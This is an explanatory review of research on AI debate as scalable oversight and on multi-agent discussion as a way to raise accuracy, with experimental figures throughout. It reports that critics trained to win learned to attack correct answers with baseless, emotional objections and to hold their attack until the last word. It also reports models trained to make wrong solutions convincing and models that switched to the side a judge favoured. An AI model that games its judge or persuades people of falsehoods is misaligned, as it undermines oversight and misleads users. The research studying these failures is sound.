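| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

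Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. Elasky and colleagues argue that, for debate to help, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two. It is not enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since this was true in all five pairings.

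Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This error matters most for reward hacking, because accepting a wrong answer trains the model to produce more like it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

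Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain in the first result fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge was given a simpler prompt. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics and reported gains in five of eight pairings. One of the new gains disappears when debate is compared with a judge who sees only the answer. On mathematics, gpt-oss scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when the judge saw only the answer, so debate avoided the harm done by one-sided argument but did not improve on a judge working alone.

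In the same update, judges were much less likely to reach the right verdict when the critic was wrong, and the researchers concluded that the judges were probably often accepting the critic's view without checking it. A commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and called the set-up a "scaffolded grader". These experiments are therefore better evidence that weaker judges benefit from a capable critic than that they benefit from competition between two debaters.

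### Selecting answers instead of training

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, used a method closer to training: best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. This shows what kind of answer a reward favours without requiring a training run.

For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question. If the solutions are ranked by score from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance that the best of n random draws is the solution ranked k is

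(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and one draw, each solution has a 2% chance of selection. With ten draws, the top-ranked solution's chance rises to 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%. Increasing n shifts probability towards solutions the judge scores highly, much as training does. The researchers selected critiques the same way, but favoured those that most reduced the solution's score.

Selecting programming solutions using the judge alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. On visual puzzles, selecting by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. On formal mathematical proofs, a critic helped, but a rebuttal made the results worse.

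A debate also gives the models more text to reason in. To control for this, the researchers let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs.

Selecting critiques for winning made almost no difference to accuracy compared with using a critic that just followed its instructions. This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found that the critic had to learn, but best-of-N selection only chooses among answers the proposer could already write. In a long training run, the proposer can discover new ways to get past a critic that never improves. Arcadia Alignment says its method can't detect tricks that a model would learn on one question and apply to others. Its main experiments also used only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

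### A failed attempt to train prover–estimator debate

The proof that a game rewards honesty assumes that the players find good strategies. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether reinforcement learning finds them in prover–estimator debate, a version designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. It works as follows:

1. A prover makes a claim and splits it into subclaims.
2. An estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
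3. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability seems most wrong, and splits it again.
4. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted checker decides whether it is true.

The estimator only has to avoid being confident in claims that might be false. Because it doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument, a prover gains less by hiding an error well.

Guan and Hou trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long reading passages. They penalised the estimator by (y − p)², where p is its stated probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always answers 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 every time. The estimator did not improve consistently, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed during training, and its reward was mostly negative throughout. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original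 claim, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 0.5.

They attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can learn from them, not merely to small models. Their experiment can't establish that, because most of it used a model with 1 billion parameters, and they updated the prover only once every five rounds, or at most twenty times in a run of 100. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave similar results, but those are still small. They say the results don't refute the protocol. The results do show that a game with a good solution in theory may give a real model too little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues ran into a related difficulty with a much stronger model, since their critic needed word limits that the theory of debate doesn't call for.

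### Prover–verifier games

A related method from OpenAI trains a model to write solutions that a much weaker model can check (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*). The researchers trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. They then trained a larger model in two roles. The "helpful" role earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" role earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced it. They then trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest solutions, and repeated the process.

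When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model became very accurate, but people with 45 seconds per solution found its working increasingly hard to judge. Training with a prover-verifier game kept solutions readable and still improved accuracy, though by less. The researchers call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid it by training one model purely for correctness and a second to rewrite the first model's solutions so that they are easy to check.

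Prover-verifier games have a basic limitation as a way to improve capability on tasks whose answers cannot be checked, because the original game needs correct answers to train both the prover and the verifier. A developer who has those answers can use RLVR and get a more accurate model. The commercial appeal of the games is that they make a model's outputs easier to read. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes understandable text as crucial to making language models helpful.

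There is little public evidence that OpenAI has used these games in a product. Press reports have described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI, a model that researches and grades another model's answers. Its grades would provide a reward for tasks whose answers have no simple check, but the description fits an ordinary AI judge as well as it fits a prover–verifier game.

### One result with two descriptions

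When a judge makes mistakes, a model can earn more reward either by answering correctly more often or by getting more wrong answers accepted. A good critic makes it harder to get wrong answers accepted, so the model has to get better at the task. Safety researchers would describe this result as a reward that follows the truth more closely, and capabilities researchers would describe it as a model that solves more problems, but a developer who trains on the reward necessarily gets both.

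Kenton and colleagues similarly suspect that debate peaks higher because a judge who stays reliable lets the model keep learning mathematics for longer before it turns to persuasion.

Some other remedies for reward hacking don't make the model more capable. A developer can stop training early, or penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. Both measures limit what the model learns from the reward, whether good or bad. Debate aims to improve the reward itself, so greater capability is part of how it works.

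Still, a model can become more capable even as the judge becomes less reliable. In one test with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to mislead the judge. Training soon overrode Alice's instruction, because solving the problems earned more reward. Bob kept inventing errors, which made the judge less reliable, but Alice's accuracy rose to about the same peak as without these instructions. A noisy reward can teach a model a great deal if it still favours correct answers on average. Measuring only Alice's accuracy would not have revealed that oversight had become worse.

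How much capability debate adds also depends on what the developer would have used instead:

- **RLVR.** Debate adds nothing, since its peak in the Gemini experiment was 2.6 points lower.
- **The same weak judge, with training stopped at the best moment.** Debate adds 2.1 points.
- **The same weak judge, with no way to find the best moment.** Debate adds more, because accuracy under the judge alone keeps falling after the peak.
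- **A stronger judge.** The benefit is unknown, and could be small.

The last comparison matters because developers who care only about performance don't need a weak judge. In the successful pairings that Elasky and colleagues studied, debate brought the judge's macro-F1 to within 3 points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could skip the debate and use the critic's verdicts. A stronger judge might also be exploitable, as the invented usage policies show, so a critic could still be useful. But the main reason to keep a weak judge is that developers may have grounds to trust it more than the strong model, so keeping it serves safety and does little for capability.

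Safety researchers carried out the Gemini experiment, so if Google adopted debate training, they would have contributed directly to any resulting gain in performance. But their paper reports only an experiment, not a change in how Google trains its products. Other researchers were already using adversarial critics to improve performance. *RLAC* (2025) trains models on free-form writing tasks in which a good answer has to meet many requirements. Checking them all would be laborious, so a critic picks one that the answer probably fails, and a separate validator checks it. The critic is rewarded if the answer fails, and the writer if it passes. This resembles debate, although the validator settles a narrower question than a debate judge does. *RLAC* appeared nine months before the Gemini results, which suggests that developers would have tried something similar without them.

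### Moving to tasks without known answers

All of the debate experiments used tasks with known answers, because otherwise the researchers could not have measured accuracy. Nobody has yet shown that the results carry over to tasks where developers can't use RLVR.

There is reason to expect debate to do worse where answers can't be checked. In mathematics, a false claim usually contradicts something the judge can work out. If Alice and Bob disagree about whether a research plan is promising, the judge may have nothing reliable to test their arguments against. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones in such cases. The condition that Elasky and colleagues identified would also be harder to confirm. A developer can't easily find out whether the critic evaluates research plans better than the judge does, because that requires plans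 whose quality is already known.

The mathematics experiments, however, may have made debate look less useful than it could be. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. Even after Bob exposed a real mistake, the judge might have had to solve the problem to reach a verdict. By contrast, showing that the dam report's flood estimate omits the wettest year would be a good reason to reject a review that overlooked it. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could similarly expose a hidden causal assumption in a scientific proposal, but they have not tested this.

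Researchers could narrow the gap by planting errors in long engineering reports and training models to review the reports, using a judge who doesn't know where the errors are. They could then measure how many errors the models find. But people can only plant errors they know about, so a model that learns to find a deleted row in an appendix might still miss an assumption that none of the engineers thought to question.

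## Discussion among several models as a way to raise accuracy

In multi-agent discussion, models read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. There is no judge and no reward for winning. Developers use it to get better answers from models they already have, so it is capability research by design. It is less clear how much the discussion itself adds and whether the idea came from safety research.

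### The 2023 method

The standard version comes from researchers at MIT and Google Brain. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly used three copies of ChatGPT:

1. Each copy answers the question separately.
2. Each copy then reads the others' answers and gives an updated answer, treating what it has read as advice.
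3. The copies repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If they still disagree, the most common answer wins.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy guesses the number of rubies and answers 225 gems. Another works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and answers 595. After reading this, the first copy corrects the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. One round later, it also answers 595, which is correct.

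A single copy of the model answered 67.0% of arithmetic problems correctly, a vote among three copies 69.0%, and a discussion among three copies 81.8%. On school word problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every copy started with a wrong answer but the group reached the right one, which a vote could not have done.

However, the comparison with voting gives discussion an advantage, because the vote used three answers per question while the discussion used at least six. The four-point lead on word problems is also about the size of the margin of error, since each test had only 100 problems.

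### What voting achieves without discussion

If a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right 78.4% of the time, even though no copy of the model has read another's answer. All three answers are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441.

With nine independent answers, the accuracy of a majority vote rises to 90.1%. Three copies that discuss a question for three rounds also produce nine answers, so 90.1% is the fair comparison for their discussion. A discussion that reached 85% would improve on one model's 70% but would still be less accurate than the vote.

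Real models gain less than this because their mistakes overlap. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) uses a standard formula in which n answers with correlation ρ count as n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, nine answers count as about 2.6, and no number of answers counts as more than about 3.3. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of three independent answers is right only 35.2% of the time.

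### Discussion and voting at equal cost

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 23 open models. It compares three rounds of discussion among three copies of a model with a vote over nine separate answers. The table shows average accuracy on the three tests where the models had room to improve.

| Test | One model | Discussion | Vote over nine |
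|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion clearly beat a single model, but it never significantly beat the vote and lost to it on common sense. Discussion and voting produced about the same amount of text, but discussion processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the copies had to read one another's answers.

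Ferreira and colleagues also found that long discussions sometimes overflowed the model's context window without any warning. Before they corrected this error, discussion scored 1.8 points below voting, and afterwards the two were level. The same error may have affected earlier studies, so some of the more negative results in this literature may underestimate discussion.

One of the best-known of those results comes from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which tested groups of five on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single model averaged 72.0%, the best form of discussion 73.8%, and a vote over the five initial answers 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting was more accurate with both models, even though it used fewer answers. But voting's lead with Qwen depends on one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and that form of discussion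 76%. On the other six, discussion averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting stays about two points ahead even without arithmetic.

Discussion can also make a group less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three models from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and compared the accuracy of each group's vote before and after discussion. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups. On academic questions, it fell from 40% to 28% in a group of one Llama and two Mistrals. Models often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one to agree with the others. On school mathematics, accuracy rose in six of the ten groups.

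Reading other models' messages can also leave a model less room for its own reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues consider models that must fit everything they read and write into a fixed number of tokens. Suppose the limit is 1,000, the question and instructions take 150, and each message from another model takes 150. In a group of three, each model has 550 tokens left for its own reasoning. In a group of six, it has 100, which may be too few to finish a solution. Across 980 combinations of model, task, group size and limit, voting matched or beat discussion in 93%, and discussion was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The gap between voting and discussion nearly disappeared when the limit was high, so this problem matters less for models with long context windows, though the developer still pays for the tokens each model reads.

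*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), however, reports that discussion did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses that cancelled out. Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from small or older models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the strongest ones already do so well on these tests that discussion has no room to improve their scores.

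### Why discussion adds so little

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a simple mathematical model of belief. For example, a model's belief might consist of ten counters, seven for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so that it answers correctly 70% of the time. It reads five answers from identical copies and adds a matching counter for each. On average 3.5 of those answers are right, so its new belief in the right answer averages (7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5), which is still 70%. A particular discussion may move the model towards the right answer or away from it, but the average stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

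This conclusion assumes that the models count answers without assessing the reasoning behind them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) drops that assumption. Suppose the model also adds five counters based on its own assessment of the arguments, and on average 4.5 of them go to the right answer. Its belief then rises to (7 + 3.5 + 4.5) / (10 + 5 + 5), or 75%. If an average of only 3.5 go to the right answer, the assessment adds no information and the belief stays at 70%.

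Discussion helps only if models can tell good arguments from bad ones, much as judged debate relies on a judge who checks the critic's claims. Even then, Liu and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain shrinks with each round. The copies also grow more alike as they read the same material, which makes the final vote less useful. This fits the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, where almost all the benefit came from the first exchange.

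Choi and colleagues tested how much discussion would improve if models never abandoned a right answer. They used the answer key to lock in each correct answer as soon as a copy gave it, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 71% to 83%. This overstates the possible gain, because on multiple-choice questions the rule also locks in lucky guesses. Their best method without the answer key had each copy sometimes adopt the majority's answer. It reached 76.3%, just below the plain vote.

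The best case for discussion involves models with different weaknesses. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for mistakes in GPT-4's responses. In their version of debate, each model quotes its evidence, points out weaknesses in its own case and concedes good points, and then one of the models gives a verdict. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B together scored 83.5 over ten runs, compared with 81.0 for the better of the two alone. The method also beat voting with up to 28 model calls.

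Their measure, called F2, counts missed errors more heavily than false alarms, so a checker that flags too much can still score well. If 60% of the responses contained a mistake, a checker that flagged every response would score 88. Mixing models also doesn't guarantee success. Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 mixed teams and found that discussion scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models.

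### Training on discussions

Du and colleagues suggested training one model on discussions so that it could learn to give the group's answer by itself. This is a form of distillation, and three later projects tried versions of it.

In *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025), Srivastava, Bi and colleagues at Virginia Tech trained six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Three models discussed each mathematics problem, and reinforcement learning then rewarded a single model mainly for matching the group's answer, so no correct answers had to be supplied. On a hard set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points over the original models and 2.4 points over the three-model discussions. The smallest model improved most, from 42.0% to 55.9%. A second round of discussion and training added little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

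That experiment doesn't show that the models learned from the discussion, because Srivastava and colleagues did not train a model on the results of a plain vote for comparison. They did find that training only on problems that led to discussion worked less well than also including problems on which the models had agreed from the start. The larger set may have helped simply because it was larger.

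In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Columbia University had three copies of a model discuss a problem. They then trained the model to prefer reasoning that led to the majority's answer over reasoning that didn't. They used four models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. After training, Llama-8B's accuracy on competition mathematics when it answered alone rose from 22.9% to 46.0%.

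The starting scores were low partly because the researchers compressed the models and limited each response to 256 tokens. Some of the improvement came from learning to finish within the limit, though the researchers report that gains persisted without these restrictions. In a more informative comparison, they used the same kind of preference training to train other copies on a vote over the initial answers. Training on discussions did better in all eight combinations of model and test. On competition mathematics, for example, Llama-8B gained 17.1 points from discussions and 3.7 from votes. A different training method that also used votes slightly beat discussion for the smallest model, so the choice of training method matters too.

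Liu and colleagues at the University of Maryland built on RLVR, which does require correct answers. Their model solves a problem several times, reads two of those solutions, often ones with conflicting answers, and tries again. Training rewards correct answers both before and after this reading. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-8B on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| How the model answers | Ordinary RLVR | With training on its own conflicting solutions |
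|---|---|---|
| One answer | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| Vote among five | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| Discussion among five | 53.6% | 61.6% |

Discussion was slightly worse than voting after ordinary RLVR but 4.9 points better after the new training, which supports the idea that models have to learn to assess what they read. The advantage would probably be smaller with equal compute, because discussion used ten answers and voting used five. The new method also generated up to twice as many answers per problem during training, so extra practice may explain part of the improvement.

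### Whether this is a spillover from safety research

Du and colleagues say that Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* inspired their method. They cite the 2018 debate proposal only as related work, calling it the most similar earlier approach and noting that it relies on human judges. Their stated aim was to improve reasoning and reduce factual errors.

Wynn and colleagues give a different history, in which multi-agent debate began as a method for scalable oversight and the discussion form came later. The papers were published in that order, and Du's team clearly knew of the safety work by the time they published. It may have influenced them more than their citations suggest. But neither paper offers evidence that the safety proposal led to the discussion method, and the shared name makes the connection look closer than it is. Samanta and colleagues, for instance, cite the 2018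 proposal as a way of combining answers when a model is in use, although it was mainly meant for training.

Even if Du's team got the idea from safety research, that research could be credited only with what discussion adds to voting, because voting has a separate history. Nguyen and colleagues trace its mathematics to the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed jury decisions in 1785, and mainstream AI researchers were taking votes among a model's answers before 2023. For untrained copies of one model, discussion adds roughly nothing to a vote that uses the same amount of compute. Training on discussions produces larger gains, but the Maryland researchers built on RLVR and on Choi's analysis of voting, neither of which came from research on judged debate.

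Multi-agent discussion is therefore poor evidence that safety research on debate has sped up AI, because its main reported gains come mostly from voting.

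## Debate training and persuasion

Unlike multi-agent discussion, debate training reinforces whatever makes the judge choose a model's side. A model can win by finding a real error and explaining it clearly, but also by getting the judge to accept a falsehood or doubt something true. Critics worry that debate training will make models better at misleading the judge, and therefore better at misleading people who ask them ordinary questions.

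An oversight researcher wants a model that finds more errors in a report on a dam, but not one that can talk a regulator into approving an unsafe dam. Greater skill at misleading the regulator would be an unintended externality that makes oversight harder.

Proponents of debate hope that honesty is the better way to win. Irving and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, debaters gain more from skill when they defend the truth. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues therefore expected debate to become more useful as models got better at making convincing but incorrect arguments, because an opponent could point out the lies.

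### More persuasive debaters and more accurate judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this hope with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read a story, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a tempting wrong one. The judge never saw the story, but the debaters could quote from it. A program marked the quotations that matched the text, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those.

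One debater counted as more persuasive than another if the judge chose its answer in more than half of their debates. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping answers the second time, so that neither benefited from having the easier side. This measure doesn't require an answer key, so a developer could use it even on questions whose correct answers nobody knows.

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them. They mainly used best-of-N selection, in which the debater generated up to 16 versions of each argument and a second model, which had not read the story, picked the most convincing one. For comparison, they ran consultancies, in which a consultant argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

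| Help for the judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The consultants' arguments for wrong answers improved more than their arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training on human feedback had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers, leaving more room to improve at deception. If a consultant always won, the judge would be right half the time.

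Better verdicts in debates do not imply that the debaters have become worse at defending falsehoods. Khan and colleagues give each debater one rating, C, for arguing the correct answer and another, I, for arguing the incorrect one. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the correct side wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400))

Suppose training raises C from 0 to 200 and I from −50 to 50. The judge's accuracy then rises from 57% to 70%. However, the trained model arguing for a falsehood now beats the untrained model arguing for the truth 57% of the time, up from 43% before training. The judge does better only because the honest side improved more than the dishonest side, and this doesn't help someone who talks to the trained model with no debater arguing the other side.

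The hidden story also made the judge's task unusual, because the judge mainly lacked information and the debaters could supply it in a form the judge could trust. A debater with the wrong answer could pick misleading quotations but couldn't pass off invented ones as genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without the quotation checker, that debater could have made up a different story in which its answer was right.

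Samuel Bowman says in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that training debaters to win doesn't immediately lead to deception, because they have to support their claims with evidence, such as scientific papers or code that the judge can run. Michael (2024) notes in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that DeepMind researchers did not get positive results for debate on tests of general and scientific knowledge, where there was no hidden text to quote.

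### Training debaters to win

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model on the same kind of question. The model wrote two versions of each speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had adjusted using people's verdicts because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

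After training, the debater beat its earlier version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained a consultant. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before training and about 50% afterwards, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant appeared to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then tested both with GPT-4o, a judge that had not been used in training. Win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 across versions of the debater, compared with 0.51 across versions of the consultant. Some of the consultant's methods apparently worked only on the judge it had trained with.

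This is good news about what debate teaches, but it also makes transfer to people more plausible. A skill that works on several judges might also work on a person, while a trick that exploits a quirk of one model probably wouldn't. Here the skill seems to have been using evidence, but a program was checking the quotations, and the experiment did not test whether the debater would have quoted accurately without that check.

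The opponent's replies seem to have mattered little. When the judge read side-by-side arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's case, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. The judge was also as accurate after one-round debates, which left no chance to reply, as after two-round debates. It benefited mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers. Arnesen and colleagues think that having an opponent during training may also have discouraged superficial tactics such as repetition.

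### A critic that learned to attack correct answers

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics problems, without hidden texts or checked quotations. A proposer solved a problem, a critic responded, and a judge decided whether the solution was valid. In a longer version, the proposer could reply to the critique, and the critic then spoke again. The debaters were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the weaker judge was a Llama model with 8 billion.

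The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate did better than training on the judge's verdict without a critic, but worse than RLVR. When the judge was the same kind of Qwen model as the debaters, all the methods produced similar accuracy. That judge could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training.

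But the judges' verdicts got worse. After the first 50 steps of training on the longer version, the weak judge was right much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack the solution in its final statement. The stronger judge also began rejecting more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and smaller.

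Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. One is that the critic always gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution, and no extra reward for honesty. Suppose the proposer is right 80% of the time. A critic who objects only to real errors, and always convinces the judge of them, wins 20% of the debates. A critic who attacks every solution wins those debates too, and if the judge believes half of the baseless attacks, it wins 60% overall. Honest criticism wins less often as the proposer improves. When the proposer is right 90% of the time, the honest critic wins 10% of the debates, while the other critic still wins 55%.

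The other feature is that the critic speaks last. A proposer can answer an objection that the critic raises early, so the critic does better to agree at first and save the objection for the end, when nobody can reply.

The proposer could still learn because training compared each solution's score with the average score of eight attempts at the same problem, which cancels out any attack that lowers every score by the same amount. Suppose the critic has persuaded the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still score above the average, so training makes them more likely.

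These results come from a single run of each method, and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. The researchers suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is baseless, or having both sides give their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether such changes would solve the problem or just lead the critic to subtler tactics.

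Asking a model to criticise does not by itself produce this behaviour. Elasky and colleagues tested critics that had no debate training and were free to agree. These critics fabricated objections in about 1% of cases on visual puzzles and 3% to 11% on programming problems. Rewarding critics for winning probably causes the behaviour, since the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained also learned to exploit their judge.

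The critic's behavior can matter even if users see only the proposer's answers, because in self-play one model learns both roles. Reviewing a dam report is much closer to the critic's job than to the proposer's, so a model that has learned to condemn sound work could raise false alarms about a safe dam.

The debate format may also matter. In the original proposal, the debaters narrow the argument to a claim that the judge can check, but in most experiments the judge weighs the whole exchange. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the second format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

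### Arguing for what a model believes

A speaker who defends a false claim may believe it, so they are not necessarily lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this distinction using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answers stayed consistent. The models then argued for and against their own views before a less capable judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

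All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. This fits the hope that insincere arguments are at a disadvantage, but a model's sincere view can be wrong, and its greater persuasiveness then helps spread the error.

The judge's own opinions may also explain part of the result. On a typical question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters tended to share the judge's opinions, they would have won more often with their own views even if their insincere arguments were just as good. When another model compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' views, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant.

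The researchers also described a judge who was likely to disagree with the models, then let the models choose a side. The models often dropped their own view and chose the one they expected the judge to hold. They had received no debate training, so ordinary training had already left them willing to put persuasion ahead of their stated beliefs.

### From model judges to people

People and models can respond differently to debate, so skill at persuading a model does not necessarily carry over to people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half the human participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a consultant made no significant difference.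 Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Some persuasive tactics work on both human and model judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) prepared 64 debates about detective stories. In each debate, one side used a rhetorical tactic aimed at a known weakness in human judgment, such as a tendency to trust long or technical-sounding arguments. They kept a debate only if the tactic won over at least one of six model judges and turned none against the side using it. They then asked 369 people to judge either one of these debates or a version without the tactic.

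The tactics shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The guilty suspect's accuser and the innocent suspect's accuser used them equally often, so the tactics did not favour the truth. None of the four types of tactic had a statistically significant effect by itself.

This is the closest evidence that tactics that sway model judges can also sway people, but the debaters used them because the researchers told them to, not because they had learned to in training. The opponents also could not expose the tactics, since their speeches came unchanged from the original debates. Exposing them might have helped. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a tactic, but they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.

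Speaking last may also help a debater less when the judge is a person. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the model judge strongly favoured the second speaker when the debaters took turns. By contrast, the people in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That study had only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference may come from the stories rather than the order. If the order did cause it, the critic's strategy of leaving its attack until the end might be less effective on a person.

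A direct test would compare the same model before and after debate training, letting each version talk to people without an opponent and measuring how often it convinced them of something false. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Arnesen and colleagues measured how convincing a model was without an opponent, but they used a consultant they had trained separately, and its audience was another model.

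The missing test matters because people rarely use AI in a debate format. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer with the judge in a consultancy. When a developer releases a debate-trained model, users get a model trained to convince a judge, without the opponent that was meant to keep it honest.

### Training chatbots to persuade people

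There is much better evidence about models trained specifically to persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). The conversations covered 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions in the prompt up to 27%, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). These are relative increases, so a 51% gain would raise a 10-point shift in opinion to 15.1 points. The more persuasive models tended to give less accurate information.

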